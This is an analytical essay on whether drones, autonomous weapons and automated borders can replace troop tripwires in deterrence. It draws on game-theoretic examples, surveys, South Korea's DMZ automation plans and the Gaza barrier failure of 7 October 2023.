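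The drones over Poland belonged to the intruder, but NATO would own the machines in an unmanned line on the ground, and Russia could shoot at them with less fear of the consequences. It could attack the line piece by piece, jamming a radar one week and shooting down a patrol drone the next, with each loss too small to justify a strike, as in Schelling's salami tactics. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated attacks on drones would eventually bring a stronger response, especially if they damaged a state's ability to operate. On a border, that damage would be a gap in the defenses, which an attacker could use before the owner decided it had lost too much.

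## Cheap or automatic weapons as a signal of resolve

If governments respond mildly when somebody destroys their machines, a guarantor that replaces soldiers with machines needs another way to convince an attacker that it will fight. Some strategists think the machines can provide one, even if nobody on the guarantor's side dies. One argument is that a government is more likely to carry out a threat that costs it little, and drones and robots make fighting cheaper. Another is that a government can set a machine to respond automatically, so that no leader can back down.

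### Threats that are cheap to carry out

If costly signals are the most credible, American soldiers in Cold War Germany were a very good signal, because keeping them there took money and years of political effort and put American lives at risk. In *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, Zegart (2014) argues that drones may reverse this rule, making cheaper threats more credible. A Reaper drone cost about $12 million, roughly a tenth of the price of an F-22 fighter, and its crew could sit in Nevada. Keeping one American service member in Afghanistan for a year cost $2.1 million. Polls showed strong public support for using drones against terrorists. An adversary therefore has good reason to believe a president who threatens to send drones "all day long, with no risk to me".

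Zegart adds that sending troops shows a willingness to start a fight but not to sustain it. The American withdrawals from Lebanon and Somalia are consistent with this. An attacker who thinks Americans cannot tolerate casualties, as the Chinese admiral quoted earlier did, may worry more about a weapon that puts no American lives at risk than about troops.

In 2018 Zegart published a survey of 259 senior foreign military officers. She concluded that costly signals are less credible than theorists had assumed and that drones can show resolve in new ways. She also drew on criminology research suggesting that the certainty of punishment deters better than its severity. Red-light cameras, for example, cut violations more than extra police patrols and higher fines did.

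An automated border is a little like a traffic camera, since it can catch almost everyone who crosses. A small fine is enough to outweigh the few seconds a driver gains by running a red light, but an army that takes a province gains far more and may accept the certain loss of some vehicles. The comparison works better for smugglers and small raids than for an invasion.

The survey is also only indirect evidence about tripwires. It covered drones used for coercion, not a guarantor defending an ally, and Zegart expected most of the relevant confrontations to pit a state with armed drones against one without them, which would not be the case with Russia. Zegart sat on the board of Kratos, an American drone manufacturer, when the article appeared, and the journal disclosed this.

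Cheap weapons can also weaken a signal. If a government would lose little by fighting, its threat to fight is weak evidence of how much it values the ally. The attacker may believe the government will send drones but expect it to give up rather than send soldiers if the drones fail.

The drones may also do too little harm to deter. In the worked example, the attacker loses 30 if the guarantor fights, so it is deterred if p, its estimate of the chance that the guarantor fights, exceeds 0.25. If the guarantor responded with a drone campaign that inflicted a loss of 2, the attacker's expected payoff would be 10(1 − p) − 2p = 10 − 12p, and p would have to exceed 0.83.

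### Weak and strong opponents

Sterbenz and Trager agree that cheaper weapons make some threats easier to believe, but mainly when the opponent cannot do much damage in return. They write the condition for fighting, described earlier, as

pv − c > 0,

where p is the state's own chance of winning, not the attacker's estimate as in the worked example. Autonomous weapons lower c, the cost of war, so a state becomes willing to fight over things that were not worth a war before.

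Against a weak opponent, the cost of war, c, can fall substantially. In Fearon's models, the lower the cost of war, the less costly the signal a resolved state needs to show its resolve. A strong state that moves drones to a weak neighbor's border can therefore be credible without putting soldiers there, and Sterbenz and Trager expect governments to come to see tripwires as too costly for such disputes.

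This has drawbacks for the strong state. Moving drones is cheap, so it reveals less about the state's resolve than mobilizing an army used to. Private diplomacy also becomes less informative, because a state that would easily win a war risks little by making demands. Sterbenz and Trager expect strong states to rely more on their reputation for carrying out threats, and sometimes to fight just to protect it. They also expect them to pick more quarrels over minor issues.

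In a war against a strong opponent, most of the harm a country suffers comes from enemy attacks on its homeland, which unmanned weapons at the front do not prevent. No foreseeable defense can stop every missile. Sterbenz and Trager think that mobilizing cheap autonomous weapons against a nuclear power would be "vastly insufficient" to show a willingness to bear such a war. They expect tripwire forces to remain useful in these conflicts, and they expect a willingness to risk soldiers' lives to become an even stronger signal as machines take over more of the fighting.

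To illustrate the difference with the worked example, suppose that machines halve the cost of a war against a weak opponent, but halve only the cost of deploying forces against a strong one. If deployment makes up a tenth of the cost of war against the strong opponent, machines lower c by 5 percent. As before, the attack either destroys the guarantor's machines (a = 0.5) or kills its soldiers (a = 5).

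| War the guarantor expects | Range of c | p if the attack destroys machines | p if the attack kills soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 to 15 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Weak opponent | 2.5 to 7.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Strong opponent | 4.75 to 14.25 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Strong opponent, war twice as costly | 9.5 to 28.5 | 0 | 0.08 |

Against the weak opponent, p is far above the threshold of 0.25 even without soldiers, as long as the response would still inflict a loss of 30 on the attacker. Against the strong opponent, p reaches the threshold with soldiers but not with machines, as Sterbenz and Trager predict.

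The last row supports Sterbenz and Trager less well. When war is costly enough, soldiers still do better than machines, but they also fail to deter, and *a* would have to rise to 8.25 to reach the threshold. Sterbenz and Trager would say that the signal then has to be larger, such as a bigger garrison. But no government can be sure that more deaths would make its successors choose a ruinous war.

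Russia and North Korea are strong opponents in this sense because they have nuclear weapons. Cheap signals are therefore least likely to work on the borders where a guarantor's commitment is most in question. Sterbenz and Trager do not test their theory, but it is consistent with the doubts about American promises that the Cold War tripwires were meant to address.

They also distinguish between installing weapons abroad, which shows a general interest in a region, and moving forces during a crisis, which shows resolve over a particular issue. Because an automated line is a permanent installation, it may convince an attacker that the guarantor cares about eastern Europe, but it is weak evidence that the guarantor would fight for a particular town in a given crisis.

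### Which savings strengthen a commitment

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, models a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It concludes that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the chance of winning, lowering the economic cost of fighting or raising its political benefits. None of these effects is certain, but each would give America's competitors slightly more reason to use force against a third country.

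The dissertation recommends that the United States respond with technology that improves its chance of winning and lowers the cost of mobilizing. These improvements make its commitment more credible and so help deter an attack. The dissertation contrasts this technology with technology that reduces the economic cost of fighting.

In Sterbenz and Trager's simple condition, by contrast, a saving of 1 has the same effect wherever it comes from. Timing is one possible reason to treat mobilization differently. A guarantor has to mobilize before it fights, when it can still decide to stay out, and an attacker planning a fait accompli is betting that the effort of mobilizing will deter the guarantor. The economic costs of fighting come later.

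On this reasoning, an automated line helps in that its weapons are already at the border. But the guarantor would still have to send the heavy forces needed to retake lost ground. Storing those forces' tanks and ammunition near the frontier might do more to make a counterattack credible than adding guns to the fence.

The dissertation also tested whether robotic weapons would make the Russian public more willing to support a military intervention. The weapons made no significant difference in the scenario, and moral arguments had the most influence. If the guarantor's public reacts the same way, sparing soldiers' lives may increase support for a war less than Zegart expects. However, Russians' answers about an intervention by their own country are only a rough guide to how the guarantor's public would react.

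### The doomsday machine

Even when a threat is cheap to carry out, a leader still has to decide to do so. If war would harm the leader's country more than losing the ally would, the attacker can expect a sensible leader to decide against it. Schelling illustrated one solution with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. This works only if the other driver sees the wheel being thrown out.

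Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, took the idea to its extreme in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. He imagined a device that could destroy all human life, buried deep underground and connected to a computer with sensors across the United States. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, the computer would set off the device. Kahn thought this "doomsday machine" would be frightening, nearly certain to respond and easy to understand, all of which are useful in a deterrent. He rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill everyone.

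In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built an automatic doomsday machine but has not yet announced it when an American bomber attacks. *Strangelove redux* (2019), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes how the president's science adviser complains that the machine is pointless if it is secret.

The Soviet Union later built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once activated, it monitored for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it could not, authority to launch passed to officers in a bunker, who could fire small rockets that would transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles. Unlike Kahn's machine, it left the last step to people. Dead Hand was meant to ensure retaliation, but it was a poor signal because Moscow did not advertise it and the outside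 world learned the details only after the Cold War.

Reiter, who doubts that governments like to tie their hands, writes that perhaps the most extreme way to do so is to give a computer the power to carry out a commitment. Reiter argues that this makes the commitment credible because a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

### Automated nuclear threats over Estonia

The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz asked in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) whether a nuclear threat is more believable when a machine would carry it out. They published the final version in a journal as *Delegating Destruction* (2026). Horowitz also worked on the CNAS survey about lost drones.

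Their scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision, while others read that an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO strike. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the orders, and the second group also read that the system was on.

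Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO struck, and said whether they supported the strike. The first two samples came from the British public, and each person read one version. The third consisted of members of Parliament, who read both versions in random order. For the second and third samples, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a leader might be able to override a real system.

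| Sample | Estimated chance of nuclear use, automated threat compared with ordinary threat | Willingness to strike Russian forces | Estimated chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No difference, about 39% for both | 9 points lower | No clear difference |

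In the first sample, 20 percent strongly opposed a strike when the threat was automated, compared with 11 percent when it was not. But 42 to 47 percent supported a strike in either case, so many respondents were willing to defy even an automated threat.

The politicians' answers are harder to interpret. They did not think a launch was more likely with an automated system, yet they were less willing to risk one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar technology, and that caution makes sense when the worst outcome is nuclear war. Politicians may also have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down from a machine. The result only partly supports the theory that automation deters by making the threat more believable.

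For tripwires, the most worrying feature of the experiment is that the threat came from Russia, which had already taken the territory and was using the automated system to keep it. The respondents were citizens of a guarantor deciding whether to come to an ally's aid. If automation made them less willing, it helps a fait accompli succeed. In the worked example, such a threat raises c and so lowers p.

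A guarantor could in principle use the same technique to protect its ally. But the United States, Britain and France have all made some commitment to keep human control over nuclear weapons, and Russia has not. Respondents in the experiment read that the system was on, so the experiment did not address how a state would prove this. Schwartz and Horowitz leave the effect of doubt about whether the system is on to later research. They also think that automation might make conventional threats more credible, but they did not test this.

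### Automatic response at a border

Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) applies the idea to a border. In his scenario, Congress wants to replace American soldiers at the Korean Demilitarized Zone with robots, and the South Korean government objects because robots cannot "die heroically". Leys describes how the United States might restore the commitment by placing weapons in advance and programming them to strike North Korean targets once a certain number of North Korean troops crossed the line. To stop Washington from calling off the strike, the weapons would cut all contact with American commanders as soon as it was triggered.

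An automated border defense could replace the hostage effect of stationed troops only if the attacker knew what would trigger it, its owner could not switch it off, and its response brought the guarantor's wider forces into the war. Each of these conditions would be hard for most automated borders to meet.

An attacker can see a gun turret from across the fence but cannot tell by looking whether it fires by itself or waits for an operator. An inspection would show only that day's setting, because software can change overnight. In Schelling's example, by contrast, the steering wheel lies on the road where everyone can see it, and the driver cannot get it back.

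The owner could demonstrate the setting by testing the weapons in public. Sacks recommends this for his imagined autonomous blockade, because a reliable weapon does not deter an enemy who doubts that it works. But public tests help the enemy find ways to defeat the weapon, and if they exaggerate what it can do, the enemy may eventually find out and call the bluff. Changing the setting may still signal something in a crisis. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame in which autonomy settings served as signals.

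Announcing the rule that triggers the response also helps an attacker evade it. If the weapons strike when 500 soldiers cross, an attacker can send 499, or send men without uniforms and claim that they are not soldiers. These conditions suit salami tactics, because the attacker knows how large an incursion the defender will tolerate. A lower trigger would leave less room for this but would make it easier for a lost patrol to start a war. With a garrison, nobody knows exactly how many deaths would lead to a response, so the attacker cannot plan to stay just below the number.

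It is also hard for owners to rule out switching the line off. They need to be able to do so for maintenance, for friendly patrols, and when refugees or farmers come too close. The United States is unlikely to choose a line that cannot be stopped, given the Pentagon's directive on human oversight. An autonomous gun may fire its first shots before anyone can intervene, which commits its owner for those few seconds, but a leader can still order a halt a minute later.

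If the owner really could not stop the weapons, it would lose the ability to offer peace. Schelling argued that a threat has to come with a believable promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. In another of Leys's scenarios, the United States and China are negotiating an armistice during a ceasefire when an autonomous American submarine, out of contact and unaware of the ceasefire, sinks a Chinese cruiser. China then breaks off the talks. Attackers on a border would have less reason to withdraw if they expected the weapons to keep firing after they did.

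Most automated lines also have too little reach to commit the guarantor. They shoot at people who cross, which is only denial, and when the attack is over or the line is destroyed, the guarantor's government still has to decide whether to go to war. To commit the guarantor, the weapons would have to strike well inside the attacker's country, as Leys imagines, or trigger orders to the guarantor's other forces.

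| Defense | Can the attacker see the setting? | Can the owner stop the response? | Does it reach the wider war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated guns | They have no automatic setting | Yes, by not firing | No |
| Guns in autonomous mode | Only through tests or probing | Yes, after the first shots | No |
| Leys's preset strikes | Only if it believes the announcement | No, if the design works | Yes |
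| Garrison of soldiers | It can see the soldiers | Leaders can withdraw them beforehand, but cannot undo their deaths | Only if leaders react to the deaths |

The garrison also fails one of the three conditions, because whether the soldiers' deaths lead to a wider war depends on politics. But that is the condition an attacker can learn something about from surveys and history, and the attacker can see for itself that the soldiers are there.

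An automatic response would not have to be certain to deter. Let x be the attacker's estimate of the chance that the machines will start the wider war by themselves. If they do not, the guarantor still fights with probability 0.15, as it would for any wrecked machine. The attacker then expects

p = x + 0.15(1 − x),

which exceeds 0.25 once x is above about 0.12. An attacker who gave even odds to each of three things, that the system was on, that nobody could stop it and that it would reach the wider war, would put x at 0.125 if these were independent. That would barely be enough to deter. For guns that only fire at intruders, x is zero, however reliable they are.

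However, a guarantor has reason not to want such a system. In the example, the ally is worth 6 and the cost of fighting, c, can be as high as 15. With a garrison in place, the guarantor would still stay out if c were above 11, but with machines that nobody could stop, it would fight at any cost and could lose as much as 9 on balance. Leys also points out that a software fault or a large North Korean exercise could set off the weapons. The attacker can make the same calculation, so if a government says it has built such a system, the attacker has good reason to suspect that the government has kept a way to turn it off.

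## South Korea's automated border with the North

South Korea has been automating the work of its soldiers on the border with the North for two decades, and it plans to withdraw most of its guards there by 2040. Leys imagines weapons on this border that would strike on their own, but almost everything South Korea has installed so far fires only on a person's order.

### The fence and its guns

The border runs for about 250 kilometers through the middle of the demilitarized zone (DMZ). South Korean soldiers watch it from small fortified guard posts inside the zone, and they guard a fence along the zone's southern edge from a chain of general outposts, or GOPs. According to Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, a 2018 agreement between the two Koreas reduced the number of guard posts from about 60 to 50 on the Southern side and from about 160 to 150 on the Northern side. Both armies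 have since reoccupied or begun rebuilding most of the posts they gave up.

In 2003 the South Korean government began funding a robot sentry for the border. Samsung Techwin and Korea University built prototypes of the SGR-A1 by 2006. It cost about $200,000 and combined cameras, a thermal imager and a laser rangefinder with a light machine gun. The design treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy. A loudspeaker plays a request for an access code, and if the person does not give the right one, the system can sound an alarm or fire rubber bullets or live rounds.

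Sources disagree on whether the sentry gun on South Korea's border can fire without a soldier's order. A 2008 study from California Polytechnic State University concluded that the gun had a fully automatic mode. Samsung Techwin, its manufacturer, replied in 2010 that the robots could watch automatically but could not fire automatically at targets. The army has kept the number of guns and their use secret, so North Korean planners may know no more than the American researchers did. If the automatic mode exists, it adds little to deterrence as long as the South denies having it.

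The army later fitted heavy machine guns at its guard posts with remote firing systems, which let soldiers shoot from a protected control room. In November 2023 the state arms agency then signed a contract with the security company S-1 for cameras with software that distinguishes people from animals. The cameras also have thermal and short-wave infrared imaging for bad weather (The Korea Times, *S. Korea to strengthen border surveillance with AI technology*). The first ones went to outposts on the eastern front and to coastal units in 2024. *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (Choi, 2026) lists the 22nd Infantry Division among the units that use them.

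| System | What the machine does | Who decides to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and cameras on the fence | Detect movement and raise an alarm | Nobody, as they have no weapon |
| SGR-A1 sentry gun | Detects and tracks people, and asks for a code | A soldier, according to the maker; possibly the gun, according to the 2008 study |
| Remote guns at guard posts | Fire on command from a control room | Officers, who order a soldier to shoot |
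| AI cameras, from 2024 | Separate people from animals | Nobody, as they have no weapon |
| Rebuilt guard posts, planned for 2029 | Detect movement with radar, cameras and lidar | An operator, by remote control |

The government may want to go further. The Ministry of National Defense's *「Defense Innovation 4.0」Fostering Robust Armed Forces of AI Science and Technology* sets out stages for building a mixed force of soldiers and machines, from remote control through an automation pilot to "full automation", and its projects include unmanned guarding of the GOPs. But another ministry document puts border surveillance in the first stage, in which software only recognizes objects, and reserves full autonomy for command systems from 2028. Neither document commits the army to guns that choose their own targets.

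### From 22,000 guards to 6,000

On 7 April 2026 Ahn Gyu-back, then defense minister, announced that AI surveillance would let the army cut its guards at the general outposts (GOPs) from about 22,000 to about 6,000. Two days later he gave 2040 as the target date and called the change "a necessity, not a choice", according to *South Korea to pivot to AI border surveillance amid baby shortage*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS.

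The reason for the cut is the low birth rate. Ahn expected the yearly number of conscripts to fall from 220,000 in 2025 to around 160,000 (The Korea Times, *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage*). The armed forces had already shrunk from about 560,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in 2025. Ahn said it was "physically impossible" to keep lining the fence with soldiers (Stars and Stripes, 2026). North Korea can see that the South has fewer young men to conscript, so it has less reason to interpret empty outposts as a sign that the South is less willing to fight. By contrast, taking Americans off intelligence flights after the EC-121 shootdown could look like a wish to stay out of a war.

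The guard force, if spread evenly over 250 kilometers, would fall from 88 soldiers per kilometer to 24. With three shifts, about 8 per kilometer would be on duty at any time, including some cooks and drivers. The remaining soldiers would watch screens, repair equipment and go out to check alarms, with mobile units ready to respond.

The South Korean army has started to reorganize its border units as surveillance becomes more automated. Brigades from the front-line divisions now take turns guarding the fence. *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI* (Hwang, 2026) reports that the 5th and 22nd Infantry Divisions will set up permanent security groups on 1 October 2027, and that larger brigades will follow if these groups work. The combat units behind the fence could then concentrate on training. An invader would meet fewer soldiers at the fence, though the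 units behind it might be better prepared.

The army plans bigger changes to the guard posts inside the Demilitarized Zone. Asia Business Daily describes a pilot post that the army is building for 14.4 billion won, about $10 million, and expects to finish in 2029. No soldiers will live there in peacetime. A tower will carry radar that works through foliage, and operators will remotely control a 12.7 mm machine gun and a 40 mm grenade launcher. Reconnaissance drones will launch from a bunker with a roof that opens.

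### Doubts about the plan

Three weeks after Ahn's announcement, Asia Business Daily's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them* reported that the military had around 500 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI software, out of an estimated 50,000 needed. The military had dropped a plan to buy 320 more for lack of space, and security rules bar it from renting computing capacity from private companies. A new underground data center would cost more than 2 trillion won.

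The shortage is real but weak evidence against the border plan. The figure of 50,000 appears to cover everything the military wants to do with AI. Recognizing a person on a fence camera takes far less computing than running a large language model, and the AI cameras in the 22nd Division were working before the shortage made the news.

Missed intruders and false alarms are a more serious problem. The arms agency expects the new software to minimize false alarms, which tire soldiers and lead them to ignore the system. On 1 January 2022 a man climbed the fence in the 22nd Division's sector and walked into North Korea. Cameras recorded him and an alarm sounded, but the soldiers sent to check found nothing wrong and left. Better software might have kept them searching. But with only a quarter of the guards, the army would have fewer people to send, and each alarm would take up a larger share of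 their time.

In *Even in the AI era, a strong military is essential*, the columnist Koo Bon-young (2026) accepts that the falling birth rate may leave the government no alternative but wants it to slow down. Koo points to the failure of Israel's sensor fence around Gaza in 2023 and quotes Joo Eun-sik, the head of a security institute: "AI can assist in surveillance, but it cannot fully replace humans." Koo asks for better thermal cameras first, and for roads that would bring troops up quickly from the second line. The roads matter more, because sensors can only show those troops where to go.

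### A broken firing pin

On 3 May 2020, a remote-controlled gun on this border failed when the South needed it. At 7:41 that morning, four 14.5 mm rounds from a North Korean guard post struck a Southern one, injuring nobody. United Nations Command (2020), the American-led body that supervises the armistice, found that the South replied 32 minutes later with two volleys of gunfire and two broadcast warnings. It concluded that both sides had violated the armistice but could not determine whether the North had fired on purpose. North Korea acknowledged the Command's request for information but gave no formal response.

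The South Korean military's account, reported by Asia Business Daily, explains much of the delay. A second article in the newspaper identifies who gave the orders.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:41 | The rounds hit the post |
| 7:45 | All the soldiers are in position |
| 7:51 | They find three bullet marks on the wall |
| 7:56 | The battalion commander hears of it and orders return fire |
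| 8:01 to 8:04 | The remote-controlled K-6 heavy machine gun does not fire, and three emergency repairs fail |
| 8:13 | Soldiers fire 15 rounds from a K-3 light machine gun that they have carried across the post |
| Later | Soldiers fire the K-6 by hand |

The cause was a broken firing pin, a metal rod that can break in any machine gun. The break delayed the return fire by 12 minutes at most, because the soldiers had spent the first 20 minutes finding out what had happened and waiting for an order. The two articles disagree on whether the regimental commander ordered the K-3 into action at 8:03 or 8:13. If it was 8:03, some of the 12 minutes were spent moving the K-3.

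After the first gun failed, soldiers were able to return fire because they had a second gun they could carry. The pilot guard post will have no soldiers, and its published design shows no gun that works without the remote system. A broken firing pin there would disable the gun until a repair team crossed mined ground, possibly under fire, to fix it.

Official accounts also differed over what the shots meant. South Korean officials said they thought the North had fired by accident, and Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, agreed, according to UPI (2020). But the defense ministry's *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020) called them a "provocation". The ministry also objected to the Command's findings and insisted that its soldiers had followed procedure (VOVWorld).

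In January 2023, a South Korean front-line unit's machine gun accidentally fired four rounds toward the North during a routine exercise in Gangwon Province. The rounds fell well short of Northern territory, and the North did not shoot back. NK News cites media reports that the unit immediately broadcast several messages saying the shots were unintentional. DMZ War's *Misfire in the ‘Z; Weapon Likely Unfamiliar to Many DMZ Vets*, a post on a veterans' website, cites reports that the gun was a remote-firing model but leaves open whether anyone was firing it remotely.

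The South handled two more accidental shots in the spring of 2025 the same way. In April a soldier at a guard post fired one round from a K-6, and the military again broadcast an explanation (The Korea Times, 2025). After the second shot, it notified the North at once and saw "no unusual activity" (Stars and Stripes, 2025). Both times the South could give a simple cause, a soldier's mistake. If software had fired on its own, officers might not have known why for days, and an explanation would have been harder for the South to write and for the North to believe.

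### Whose tripwire this is

The guards at the fence are South Koreans defending South Korea. The guarantor in the worked example valued its ally at 6, and Seoul values its own survival far more than that. If v is 20, South Korea fights even at the example's highest cost of war, 15, so p is 1 whether an invasion kills a thousand border guards or none. Removing the guards therefore does not make South Korea's promise to defend itself less believable.

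Automation also changes little for the United States, whose soldiers are mostly far to the south, although *US, South Korean troops sharpen skills near tense DMZ* (Teo, 2026) describes some still training close to the DMZ at Camps Casey and Hovey. The American-led United Nations Command (UNC) has a formal link to the border, and its statement on the 2020 shooting calls the Southern position a "UNC guard post". But the Command responded to that attack with an investigation that faulted both sides.

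An automated line on an ally's border, by contrast, has to influence a government that can still choose to stay out of the war. Success in Korea would therefore be good evidence that sensors can find intruders and that remote guns can slow them, but little evidence about whether machines can commit a guarantor to fight, because Korea's fence has never had to do that.

The hostage effect can still matter to Seoul when the attack is small. A damaged guard post on an empty hill may be worth only 6 to South Korea, and hitting back risks a larger fight. Seoul is then in the guarantor's position from the worked example, with a p of 0.6 if its soldiers have died and 0.15 if it has lost only machines. The threshold of 0.25 still applies if the North's gain and loss shrink in the same proportion. Having fewer soldiers along the fence could therefore weaken deterrence of raids without weakening deterrence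 of an invasion.

South Korea's record suggests that the gap is narrower than those numbers indicate. In 2020 its officers ordered return fire although nobody had been hurt. A government probably cares more about bullet holes in its own wall than about a drone lost over another country, as the Indian answers in the CNAS survey also suggest. But firing 15 rounds at the lower part of a guard post is a limited response, and Seoul might not risk much more over a wrecked camera tower.

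Casualties have not always brought a forceful reply either. In August 2015 mines wounded two South Korean soldiers on a patrol route. U.S. Forces Korea published the Command's finding that North Korean soldiers had recently planted them, ruling out old mines moved by rain. Seoul resumed its loudspeaker propaganda, the two armies exchanged artillery fire later that month, and the crisis ended in talks at which the North expressed regret. On 21 September 2026 another mine injured three soldiers. This time Pyongyang denied responsibility, dismissed calls for an apology and threatened to put new weapons on the border (Hürriyet Daily News, *Seoul sees no signs of new North Korean weapons on border*).

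General Kim Gyu-ha, the army chief of staff, responded by proposing that robots and drones go into the zone instead of soldiers. *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the American commander in Korea agreed, and that Kim also warned that a robot might cross the demarcation line by accident. If the next mine destroys a robot dog, the South will have lost some equipment, which is unlikely to set off a crisis like the one in 2015. Using robots would protect soldiers and help keep the border calm, but it would also make planting mines less risky for the North.

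### Warning and time to decide

Machines could make up for some of this by recording who carried out an attack. The 2015 investigators needed two days in the field to rule out stray mines, and the North could still deny everything. Footage of soldiers burying the mines would make denial harder and a firm response easier to justify, even if no one had stepped on one yet. Such evidence removes one excuse for ignoring the loss of a machine, though it does not by itself make ignoring the loss more damaging.

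A large attack is easier to detect in advance than it was in 1950, because satellites and aircraft would notice an army massing on the border. Park (2026), in *ROK military has upper hand but North Korea is closing gap*, reports that Kang Shin-chul, Ahn's successor as defense minister, still thinks the South has the advantage in conventional forces. The fence matters more for small groups that satellites would miss. To detect them, a thin guard depends on its network, and Choi warns that jamming or an attack on one hub could paralyze much of a networked force. Sentries with binoculars and a field telephone are less efficient, but the North would have to silence them one post at a time.

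The demarcation line is two kilometers from the fence, so a sensor that detects someone on foot at the line gives the army half an hour or more before that person reaches the fence. A sentry at the fence would often have less notice, especially at night or in fog. Deciding how to respond is harder, because software that separates people from deer cannot distinguish a defector from the first member of a raiding party. At present, the army responds to Northern soldiers who cross the line with warning broadcasts and warning shots.

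If an intruder ignores the warnings, a manned outpost can send a patrol to challenge him. If mobile teams instead waited at bases ten kilometers apart and drove at 30 kilometers an hour on mountain roads, a team could need ten minutes to reach a cut in the fence. By then, a walker would be more than 600 meters past it. The operator at the screen would have to choose between shooting somebody who may be trying to surrender and letting a possible raider through. More bases would shorten the drive but might require more than the 6,000 soldiers in the plan.

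## The Gaza barrier on 7 October 2023

Israel, unlike South Korea so far, has had to rely on a thinly manned fence against a large attack. On 7 October 2023, more than 5,000 men from the armed group Hamas, which ruled Gaza, and its allies crossed a border that Israel guarded mostly with sensors and remotely operated guns. They killed about 1,200 people, most of them civilians, and took 251 hostages.

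### What Israel had built

In the 2014 Gaza war Hamas fighters entered Israel through tunnels, and in 2016 the government decided to build a barrier against such tunnels. It was complete by December 2021 and cost 3.5 billion shekels, about $1 billion. According to Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology*, most of the money went to the underground section. The part above ground was a six-meter fence of a type that had proved effective only against migrants on the Egyptian border.

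PBS's *Failure at the Fence*, a film made with The Washington Post, reports that towers along the 64-kilometer fence carried cameras, radar and infrared sensors. Other towers, a few hundred meters apart, carried heavy machine guns that soldiers fired from control rooms. A former operator told the filmmakers that operators had to see a weapon and a threat before shooting at anyone, and usually fired near people to scare them away. Seven balloons also carried cameras, but three were out of service that morning.

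The army had 767 soldiers behind the barrier, according to JTA's *The IDF just released its report on Oct. 7* (2025), which cites Israeli coverage of the army's own inquiry. That is about 12 per kilometer, half of what South Korea plans to keep on its fence. They had 14 manned tanks, and one of the local division's emergency reserve battalions was training in the Golan Heights, at the other end of the country.

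The planners thought this was enough because they expected a much smaller attack. Their worst case was about 70 men crossing at two places, according to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, a summary of the inquiries that the army published in February 2025. Dany Tirza, who once ran the army's fence administration, told PBS that the fence was meant to stop one, two or three people, and that stopping an army requires military tools.

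The Jerusalem Post's *Military begins installing new technology, infrastructure along Gaza border* reports that General Staff investigators concluded that the fence had done its job of marking the border, delaying intruders and giving warning. On this view, the army's mistake was to assume that nobody could get through, or that its forces would hit anyone who tried. That is fair to the engineers, but the army should not have relied on a fence that 5,000 men could cross even when it worked as intended.

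### How the defenses went down

The attack began at about 6:29 in the morning with thousands of rockets, which sent the lookouts into shelter. Under cover of the rockets, snipers shot at cameras, and small drones dropped explosives on towers and communications equipment. Hamas called this stage "the blinding plan". Soldiers still fired some of the guns and killed some of the attackers, but Rubin and Morris's *How Hamas broke through Israel's border defenses during Oct. 7 attack* describes hundreds more arriving within minutes. The army counted 114 breaches in the fence.

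Hamas fighters stormed the regional command center near Kibbutz Re'im, a few kilometers inside Israel, and wrecked its communications. Tirza said the whole area depended on one control system. Helicopters arrived but often could not shoot, because nobody on the ground could tell the crews which people were attackers.

This dependence matters more than the loss of any particular gun. Suppose five towers cover a stretch of fence and each has an even chance of surviving an attack. If they survive or fail independently, at least one survives 97 percent of the time. If they all need the same control room, and it has an even chance of surviving, the stretch loses coverage at least half the time, however many towers are added.

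A training base at Zikim, near the coast, is a rough comparison. It belonged to a different command center, and its radios and telephones kept working. Its duty officer reached the brigade commander, who drove there and held the base, though seven soldiers were killed. Other factors may also have differed, such as the size of the attacking force.

### Warning

The sensors performed their simplest task, which was to detect people approaching the fence. Soldiers watching the screens reported people running at it, and the army declared an emergency 14 minutes after the attack began. A timeline from Rubin and Morris, Wolf and Friling (2025), in *7 key takeaways from the Israeli military's report*, and The Jerusalem Post shows that the army's understanding of events then got worse.

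| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6:29 | The first wave, of 1,154 Hamas fighters, starts to cross |
| 6:43 | The army declares an emergency |
| About 7:30 | Attackers are overwhelming the command center near Re'im |
| 8:06 | The army first reports a "combined attack" |
| About 8:45 | The first special forces reach some of the villages |
| About 11:00 | The high command begins to get a grip on the situation |
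| 14:30 | Soldiers outnumber attackers in Be'eri, one of the worst-hit villages, for the first time |

For hours the generals did not realize that the Gaza Division, which was responsible for the border, had collapsed. In principle, losing every camera on a border at once is as clear a warning as any, but somebody outside the area has to be monitoring for a loss of signal and have orders for how to respond.

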